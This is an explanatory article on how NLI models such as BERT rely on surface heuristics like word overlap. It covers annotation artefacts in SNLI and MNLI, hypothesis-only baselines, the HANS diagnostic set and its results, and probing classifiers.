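# Surface heuristics and linguistic generalisation in language models: HANS, diagnostic test sets and probing

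## How can a model pass a language test without learning the rule it tests?

A surface heuristic is a decision rule that relies on shallow properties of a text, such as the words that two sentences share. It often gives the right answer but is not valid. Linguistic generalisation means learning a rule about grammatical structure or meaning that also holds for sentences unlike any in the training data. A language model, a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text, can score well on a test of language understanding using either kind of rule. Researchers use two main methods to find out which kind a model has learned. Diagnostic sets contain test sentences on which a suspected heuristic and the correct rule give different answers. HANS, one of the best known, dates from 2019. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states to see what linguistic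 information those states hold. Around 2019, the two methods seemed to support opposite conclusions about the same models.

### The task and the models

Much of this work concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The large NLI datasets use three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained them to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

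- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Anyone who accepts the premise has to accept this too.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This may be true, but the premise does not settle it.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot be doing both.

About 2,500 crowdworkers built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, by reading photo captions and writing one new sentence per label. It has 570,152 pairs. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including phone calls, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. Half of its test pairs ("matched") come from the five genres in the training data and half ("mismatched") from the other five. NLI appealed to Williams and colleagues because,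 in their view, success requires no difficult machine learning except extracting the meanings of sentences, so a high score looked like evidence of understanding.

The main model in this section is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). They trained it in two stages. In pretraining, they hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and trained the network to fill them in. In fine-tuning, they added one output layer and trained the whole network further on labelled examples of a single task, such as MNLI. Each layer of BERT computes a vector for every token. The base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. These vectors are the model's representations, and they depend on the surrounding sentence as well as on the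 word itself. After fine-tuning, the base version got 84.6% of the matched MNLI test right and the large version got 86.7%. Always choosing the most frequent label gets little more than a third right.

### Two rules, one score

Makers of benchmarks of this kind usually collect one dataset and split it at random into training and test sets. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, pointed out that with a random split, any correlation in the training set, intended or not, holds approximately in the test set too. A model that has learned the correlation will therefore keep scoring well.

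Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs and only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". The correct rule assigns labels based on who did what. The word-overlap rule assigns "entailed" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and "not entailed" otherwise.

| Example pair (premise → hypothesis) | Correct label | Pairs of this kind | Correct rule gets right | Word-overlap rule gets right |
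|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge and the actor slept → The actor slept | entailed | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| The judge slept → The judge sang | not entailed | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| The judge saw the actor → The actor saw the judge | not entailed | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 980 (98%) |

If two rules disagree on a fraction *d* of the test pairs, their accuracies can differ by at most *d*, here 0.02. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help, because *d* stays the same. Real models also make errors, so a model that had learned the correct rule but misread 2% of all sentences would get the same 98% as a model that only compares words. A gap that small is also hard to interpret because the labels are noisy. In MNLI, an individual annotator's label matches the majority label 88.7% of the time. But on a test made up entirely of pairs like those in the third row,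 the model that had learned the correct rule would still score about 98%, while the model that only compares words would score zero.

Models can also pass a test without learning the intended rule in tasks outside language. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of this kind but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had learned location. A network that classified by shape would also have passed the first test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the training source but fails on data that differ systematically.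 Their examples include a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and guessed from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Shape is the intended solution to the star and moon task because people had it in mind, and nothing in the images marks it as the right answer.

### What the hypothesis alone gives away

Shortcuts are unusually easy to check for in NLI. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do little better than always choosing the most frequent label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran this check in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) using fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018),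 Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues removed a neural NLI model's access to the premise and trained it on ten datasets.

| Test data | Study | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI matched | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI matched (development set) | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5% | 35.5% |
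| MNLI mismatched | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| MNLI mismatched (development set) | Poliak and colleagues | 55.2% | 35.2% |

On SNLI, a classifier that never sees the premise gets two thirds of the answers right. MNLI's hypotheses give away fewer answers, but still many. The mismatched half of its evaluation data offers little protection, because the premises come from new genres but crowdworkers still wrote the hypotheses under the same instructions.

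The workers' habits explain most of this. Someone who has to produce three sentences quickly will fall back on a few tricks, and each trick leaves its own vocabulary behind. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or a beach into "outdoors". For a neutral one they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the premise did not mention. For a contradiction they negated something, or put the people in the picture to sleep, which rules out nearly any activity. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word *w* points to a label *l* by the share of the sentences with *w* that carry *l*:

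p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

The figure for "sleeping" and contradiction was 0.88. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their SNLI count, every time in a contradiction. Length is also a clue, because neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and entailed ones short. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the instructions had primed the workers, because the example about the two dogs already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick. They called such patterns annotation artefacts. A dataset can contain artefacts even if every example is labelled correctly. "The man is not sleeping" does contradict "the man is sleeping". But, as Linzen notes, "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping", and a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will get that pair wrong.

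SNLI has a pattern like the one in the invented table, because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. The three labels are about equally common, so when a hypothesis adds no new words, the answer is "entailment" roughly 96% of the time. A model that always answered "entailment" in these cases would mislabel only about 13 of SNLI's 10,000 test pairs by doing so.

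A hypothesis can give away its label through true facts about the world as well as through accidents of annotation. On one of the ten datasets, where hypotheses had the form "X was sentient", Poliak and colleagues' classifier saw only the hypothesis and still reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the best published system. It had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. On four of the ten datasets, it did no better than always guessing the most frequent label.

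To test whether full models, which see both sentences, depend on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones; on matched MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. This seems right, but hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artefacts, so artefacts need not explain the whole gap. The model's 72.7% on hard SNLI pairs is also well above what it could score using only the hypothesis cues, which mislead on those pairs.

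Cleaning the data afterwards is difficult because it can create new artefacts. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed sentences. Replacing crowdworkers with large language models has not solved the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers reach high accuracy on model-written pairs. These classifiers transferred better to other model-written data than to SNLI, so different models may produce similar artefacts that differ from those in SNLI.

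### Why training stops at the cheap rule

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, which is the average penalty over the training examples. The penalty for each example is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) argue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which introduced HANS, that if a heuristic is usually right, training does little to make the network learn anything better.

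In the invented data, a model that has learned word overlap can reduce its loss only a little further by learning grammar. A model that guesses between the two labels has an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If it learns only word overlap, it can answer "not entailed" with near certainty when the hypothesis contains a word that is not in the premise. When there is no new word, its best policy is to give "entailed" a probability of 0.96, since that label is right for 480 pairs out of 500. The average loss drops to about 0.08. Learning word overlap therefore removes 88% of the loss, and learning grammar could remove only the remaining 12%.

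About three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 20 exceptions, so training still gives the network a little incentive to get them right. But it can do this more easily than by learning syntax. It can memorise the exceptions, or learn a second heuristic that happens to cover some of them.

It is harder to say which rules are easiest for a network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues list several influences: the usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, the usual training algorithm favours simple functions, and the architecture makes some rules easier to learn than others. A convolutional network, which applies the same operation at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut in the stars and moons example. People also bring preferences to a task. Linzen suspects that it would be hard to persuade a human reader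 to ignore syntax when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers need something other than the ordinary test score to find out what a model has learned. They use the word "probing" for two different methods. In the first, they give the model carefully chosen sentences and look at its answers. McCoy and colleagues use the word this way when they describe HANS as a means to probe for heuristics. In the second, they train a classifier on the model's representations instead of looking at its answers. Belinkov (2021) defines this second method in *Probing Classifiers*. A model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, computing a representation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l* along the way. The probe *g* is a separate classifier that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a property *z*, such as each word's part of speech. It is clearer to keep "probe" for the classifier and to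 call a collection of chosen sentences a diagnostic set, or challenge set.

A model that fails on a diagnostic set may lack the information that the correct rule needs, or it may have the information and not use it, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone. When a probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the model's representations, but, as Belinkov stresses, the model's own predictions may not depend on it.

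### The puzzle of 2019

By 2019, probing results looked very good for the models. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, froze BERT and three other pretrained models and gave their probe only the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence. The probe had to name, for example, the grammatical relation between two words. It did well on syntax, but on tasks closer to meaning, the models' vectors gave a much smaller improvement over word vectors that ignore context. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found linguistic information in BERT's layers in the order an older language-processing system would have computed it: parts of speech first, then parsing, and later semantic roles (who does what to whom). Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, reported evidence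 that the geometry of BERT's vectors encodes entire syntax trees.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on whether "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge". Its accuracy on pairs of this type was 0%. They used the same released base version of BERT that Tenney, Xia and colleagues had probed, and McCoy and Pavlick worked on both papers, so neither rival groups nor different models explain the conflicting results.

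In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) note that probes can recover semantic roles from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. A model that represents the lawyer as the one called in the first sentence and the caller in the second has the information it needs to distinguish their meanings. MNLI also contains some examples that reward using this information. One possible reason the model relies on shared words instead is that BERT represented less syntax than the probing results suggested. Another is that the syntax was there after pretraining, but fine-tuning on MNLI produced a model that didn't use it.

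## How does HANS separate a heuristic from the correct rule?

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a diagnostic set of 30,000 sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of the pairs. A model that only checks for shared words gives the same answer for every pair, so it gets half of them wrong. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge".

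### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" by following three rules. The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. The constituent heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any of its constituents. A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit, such as a clause. It is a complete subtree of the parse tree, which is a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure.

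| Heuristic | A pair it gets right (entailed) | A pair it gets wrong (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

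The three heuristics are nested. Every constituent of the premise is an unbroken stretch of words, and every unbroken stretch consists of words from the premise. So whenever the constituent heuristic predicts entailment, the subsequence heuristic does too, and whenever the subsequence heuristic predicts it, so does the overlap heuristic. The reverse is not true. For example, "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken stretch of "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it is not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator is the one who danced.

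### How often the heuristics are right in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies. They counted a pair as supporting the heuristic if its label was "entailment" and as contradicting it otherwise. The share of supporting pairs shows how often each heuristic is right.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Heuristic is right |
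|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

The overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts. Subtracting the subsequence pairs leaves 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs in which the hypothesis reorders or skips words of the premise. The heuristics are least accurate on these pairs, but "entailment" is still the correct label for 82% of them, compared with about a third of MNLI as a whole. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that this may be partly because reusing the premise's words was a quick way for workers to write an entailed sentence.

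The 261 contradicting pairs are one in about 1,500 of the training pairs, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can learn to answer "contradiction" for that pattern and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, one in about 3,000. One of them has a premise about Enron executives who were free to exercise their stock options, and the hypothesis "Top Enron executives were free to exercise."

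Counterexamples are a tiny part of MNLI, but their number depends on how one matches words. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) defines overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Among about 66,000 MNLI training pairs that a simple model had trouble learning, it reports 782 with full overlap and no entailment, three times as many as McCoy and colleagues found in the whole training set.

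Taken literally, the three heuristics apply only when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues count only 2,419 such pairs in the training set, or 0.6%. The heuristics therefore cannot account for much of BERT's 84% on MNLI, which must come from looser versions of them, other cues, or real knowledge of the language. This limits their support for McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that high scores on NLI test sets may be due to invalid heuristics rather than deeper understanding of language.

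### From templates to sentence pairs

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A template for the subsequence heuristic looks like this, where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb:

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V

Filling a template's slots produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" → "The actor ran". Each template yielded 1,000 pairs, for 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in total. The template determines each pair's label, so HANS avoids the crowdworker habits that left many cues in SNLI and MNLI.

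Templates also let the researchers control for other ways of reaching the right answer. They excluded pairs like "The student read the book" → "The book read the student", because a model could reject that hypothesis as absurd without comparing it to the premise. To do this, they took their core vocabulary from an earlier study that had chosen nouns and verbs to combine plausibly, and checked their additions by hand.

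As a second control, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant constructions. Recognising that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" requires knowing that a clause can follow "believed". A model trained on the verb only in sentences like "I believed the man" would have little evidence of this.

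They also kept the three categories apart. In the pairs for the overlap heuristic, the hypothesis is never an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the pairs for the subsequence heuristic, it is never a constituent. Each heuristic therefore predicts a different pattern of accuracy on the non-entailed pairs:

| Rule the model follows | Overlap pairs | Subsequence pairs | Constituent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
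| Lexical overlap heuristic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subsequence heuristic only | no prediction | 0% | 0% |
| Constituent heuristic only | no prediction | no prediction | 0% |
| Correct rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Two labels and three scores

MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only two, "entailment" and "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" because the line between them was often unclear for their sentences. For example, one pair has the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The pair is strictly neutral, since the actor may also have helped the judge. But the premise suggests that he did not, and MNLI's annotators used a loose definition of contradiction, so the pair could also count as a contradiction.

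A model trained on MNLI chooses among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took its most probable label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". This could bias the results towards "entailment". For example, a model that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.40, "neutral" 0.35 and "contradiction" 0.25 is counted as answering "entailment", although the other two labels total 0.60. The researchers tried adding the two probabilities instead and found little difference, because the models almost always gave a single label more than half of the probability. They also tried merging the two labels before training. BERT then got 4% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, 2% of the subsequence pairs and 20% of the constituent pairs, so merging the labels after training does not explain its failure.

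Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, point out that having only two labels puts sentences that contradict the premise in the same class as sentences that are merely compatible with it. HANS can therefore show that a model wrongly accepts a hypothesis, but not whether a model that rejects one does so on the right grounds. Researchers still merge the labels this way, for example in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025).

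The overall score on HANS is nearly useless by itself. A system that always answers "entailment" gets 100% of the entailed pairs right and 0% of the others, which is 50% overall. Always answering "non-entailment" also gives 50% overall, as does tossing a coin. Separate scores for the two labels are needed to distinguish these systems. The public release makes this easy because it includes the heuristic, subcase and template for each pair, according to Hugging Face's dataset card.

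A direct test also showed that a word-comparing model fails on HANS in the expected way. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) describes a deliberately biased classifier that uses hand-designed features to capture word overlap. It classified none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS correctly.

### Four models, one pattern

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, choosing them to cover different ways of reading a sentence:

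- DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words of the premise with words of the hypothesis and ignores their order. For DA, "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" are the same input.
- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) reads the words in order with a recurrent network, which updates its internal state after each word.
- SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines words into phrases by following a parse tree. The researchers supplied the trees.
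- BERT is the only one of the four that went through pretraining before it learned from MNLI.

Their accuracies appear below, with the always-"entailment" system for comparison. The last column is the average of the six HANS scores.

| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS overall |
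|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |
| Always "entailment" | about 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The four models score near chance in the last column because they answer "entailment" to nearly everything. Random guessing would get half of the non-entailed pairs right, while BERT gets about 12% and the other three get between 1% and 6%. The ranking on MNLI is also a poor predictor of the ranking here. SPINN has the lowest MNLI score of the four but does better than DA and ESIM on all three kinds of non-entailed pairs. It loses some of this advantage on the entailed pairs, where its 93% on constituents is the lowest score. It seems slightly less likely than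 the others to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains the hypothesis's words.

BERT's averages combine very different results on individual constructions. The next table lists ten of the fifteen non-entailed constructions, with the original result for each and the mean and range over 100 further runs from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). These runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MNLI data. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer.

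| Construction | Example (not entailed) | Original BERT | Mean of 100 runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 0–66% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 0–4% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 39% | 45% | 12–72% |
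| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 25% | 41% | 4–76% |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 6% | 12% | 0–35% |
| Relative clause on the subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor → The senator saw the actor | 1% | 7% | 0–23% |
| Clause mistaken for an object | The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | 2% | 2% | 0–5% |
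| Clause after "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 50% | 41% | 14–70% |
| Main clause beside "if" or "unless" | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned → The doctors resigned | 0% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Clause after a verb like "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 22% | 17% | 2–42% |

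In the original run, BERT got at most 18% on the other five constructions. A model that always followed the overlap heuristic would score zero in every row, so BERT does something more complicated. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT rejected "The doctor resigned" about half of the time but always accepted "The lawyer danced". It may have learned that "if" casts doubt on the words right after it, without learning that the whole sentence is conditional. The nesting of the heuristics does not predict the scores either, since BERT did better on constituent pairs than on subsequence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence constructions may be harder, or that BERT may apply a broad heuristic with exceptions for some special cases.

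### How much one run can tell

The 100 runs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, but their scores on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%. The original BERT, with 0%, happened to fall at the bottom of that range. Over all non-entailed overlap pairs, the runs averaged 28%, compared with 16% for the original.

But the general finding still holds. The best of the 100 runs got only 55% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, little better than guessing. No run got above 14% on the subsequence pairs or above 24% on the constituent pairs. Runs almost always failed on passives and on main clauses beside an "if" clause, but whether they failed on swaps depended on chance.

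Scores on 30,000 pairs should not normally jump around like this. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced the cause to the templates. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a model gets pair *i* right and 0 if it does not. Over repeated training runs, the variance of the accuracy on *N* pairs then has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*)

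The first sum measures how much the answers to individual pairs vary, and the second measures how much the answers to different pairs vary together. In ten runs of BERT, overall accuracy on HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 percentage points. It would have been 0.10 if the pairs had varied independently. On MNLI the two figures were 0.24 and 0.18. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS pairs, they found blocks that matched the templates. A model that changes its answer to one pair tends to change its answers to other pairs from the same template too.

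The variance is about 230 times what independent pairs would produce, so for comparing training runs, the 30,000 pairs in HANS give roughly as much information as 130 independent ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting several runs and building future sets from more varied sentences, rather than dropping such sets. On HANS, a difference of a few points between two models, each trained once, means very little. The gap between 99% on entailed pairs and 4% on non-entailed ones is far too large for this variance to matter.

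### Are the sentences too hard?

The models' failure on HANS would be less interesting if people failed too. McCoy and colleagues tested workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and three linguists who did not know the project. The crowdworkers got 76% right and the linguists 97%. Workers from the same site had reached 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is clearly harder for people. The 76% also overstates how well the crowdworkers did as a group, because the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one of ten easy control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself.

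Garden-path sentences are hard because the beginning suggests a reading that the end rules out. In an older experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin. HANS has three garden-path constructions, including "The managers heard the secretary resigned". Some of these constructions were also among the hardest for a large prompted model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

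But difficulty alone would not produce the models' pattern of errors. Someone who guesses on confusing pairs will be right about half the time, so a model that scores close to 0% must be making systematic errors. Crowdworkers were right on 75% of entailed pairs and 77% of non-entailed ones, while BERT was right on about 97% and 12%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are unlikely to explain the human errors. This holds on average, but people could still be biased towards "entailment" on some constructions and against it on others. The linguists' 97% accuracy is better evidence that the labels are sound, although each linguist judged only one pair from each of 114 template varieties. Most of the models did very well on HANS once their training data included similar examples, so the pairs were not too hard for them to learn.

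### Do the results hold for ordinary sentences?

A model might do badly on HANS because sentences like "The tourists by the actor called the authors" are strange, rather than because the words overlap. Results on HANS alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because all of its pairs have full overlap and there are none in the same style with less overlap for comparison.

Rajaee and colleagues provided such a comparison with sentences that people wrote. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining data, on MNLI. They then tested both on all of SNLI, sorted by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. These are some of their results:

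| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| More than 0 but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |

At full overlap, the result resembles that on HANS, with almost every entailed pair classified correctly and very few of the others. In a typical failure, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise, but "the young man" does the hugging in the hypothesis, which uses only words from the premise. The strangeness of the HANS templates is therefore not the main cause of the failures. The exact figure of 13.3% needs some caution, because pairs with full overlap and no entailment are rare in SNLI, and labelling errors make up a larger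 share of a rare group. Rajaee and colleagues note that such groups contain noisy examples, and a model that answers "entailment" may be right where the label is wrong.

The table also shows that BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 13% to 83% once the hypothesis contains even about one new word. The bias towards "entailment" is therefore confined to full overlap, so HANS tests a narrower weakness than people often assume. At low overlap, the models have the opposite bias. BERT gets barely more than half of the entailed pairs right when fewer than a fifth of the words match. An example of such a pair is "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and a hypothesis that describes the same scene in different words. HANS has no pairs of this kind, so a model can get a perfect score on it and still rely on overlap whenever overlap is low.

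### Doubtful labels

Some of HANS's labels are open to dispute. Logically, "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker, since the tourists could be lying or mistaken, but in everyday reading people tend to believe what others report. Linguists call a verb veridical if a sentence with that verb entails the clause that follows it, so "knew" is veridical and "said" is not. Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, examined 137 verbs and found that both people and models tend to treat verbs as veridical, BERT more strongly than people. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) also notes that people tend to judge the clause true whichever kind of verb comes before it.

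Kalouli and colleagues see a general conflict here between logical inference, where the hypothesis must be true, and common-sense inference, where it only has to be probably true. MNLI's creators wanted natural judgements from ordinary people, whereas the labels in HANS follow the stricter standard. A model that learned MNLI's standard well could lose points on HANS for that reason alone, for instance by judging that "Probably the artists saw the authors" entails "The artists saw the authors".

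Leaving out the constructions that could be disputed changes BERT's score little. Its original accuracy, averaged over all fifteen non-entailed constructions, is 12.1%. Without the clauses after verbs like "said" and the adverbs like "probably", it is 11.7%. Also leaving out the three garden-path constructions, which people find hard, raises it to 14%. BERT does worst on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail "The senators helped the managers" under any standard of inference, strict or loose.

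### What a score on HANS licenses

In their main conclusion, McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behaviour is consistent with their having adopted the heuristics. HANS records only answers, and different internal rules can produce the same answers. A model might compare word lists, or it might answer "entailment" when the similarity between two sentence vectors exceeds some threshold. Rajaee and colleagues' results make it more likely that overlap matters in some form, but they do not identify the mechanism either.

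The scores are also weak evidence that the models learned three separate heuristics, because the overlap heuristic alone predicts failure in all three categories. DA has no access to word order, so overlap is the only one of the three it could have learned. ESIM's scores are nearly identical to DA's, so there is no evidence that it distinguishes between the heuristics. Only SPINN's and BERT's scores differ across the categories in ways that need further explanation.

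A good score is harder to interpret than a bad one. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compares fine-tuned models' scores on MNLI and on the separate parts of HANS. Models that resist the overlap heuristic tend to do better on MNLI, but those that resist the constituent heuristic tend to do worse on MNLI and on most other diagnostic sets. The paper conjectures that the models resisting the constituent heuristic are failing to acquire syntax. A model that cannot recognise which stretches of the premise are constituents cannot apply the heuristic, so it avoids the mistake without knowing the correct rule. For all three heuristics, models that did better on the non-entailed pairs tended to do worse on the entailed ones, as one would expect if some of them had simply become less likely to answer "entailment".

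## Why did models fail HANS, and what makes them pass?

There are three possible explanations for BERT's failure on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge". Its architecture may have been unsuited to using syntax. Pretraining may have given it too little syntactic knowledge. Or it may have had the knowledge, but MNLI contained too few examples that connect syntax with entailment. In that case, training on a modest number of such examples should fix the problem.

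### Evidence from the original experiment

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. Their main evidence was Yoav Goldberg's 2019 finding that the released version of BERT they used is good at subject-verb agreement. To choose "were" over "was" in "The letters from the lawyer were late", a model has to find the subject, "letters", and ignore the nearer noun. Fine-tuning on MNLI involves far less text than pretraining, so they thought it unlikely to have changed what BERT could represent. BERT could probably identify the subject of "The judge called the lawyer", but MNLI did little to train it to use that information when judging entailment.

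They also drew on SPINN, the model that reads sentences by following a parse tree. It got 11% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right, compared with 3% for DA and 1% for ESIM, which were trained on the same data. McCoy and colleagues inferred that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's architecture let it use this evidence. The result is weak support for that claim, because nearly all of SPINN's lead comes from two constructions, clauses after "if" or "unless" (29%) and clauses joined by "or" (20%). It scored between 0% and 2% on the other three.

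SPINN's input included parse trees that were generally correct, but it still got only 3% of the subject-object swaps right and none of the non-entailed passives. A model can therefore have syntactic information in its input and not use it, so a lack of that information can't fully explain why models failed HANS.

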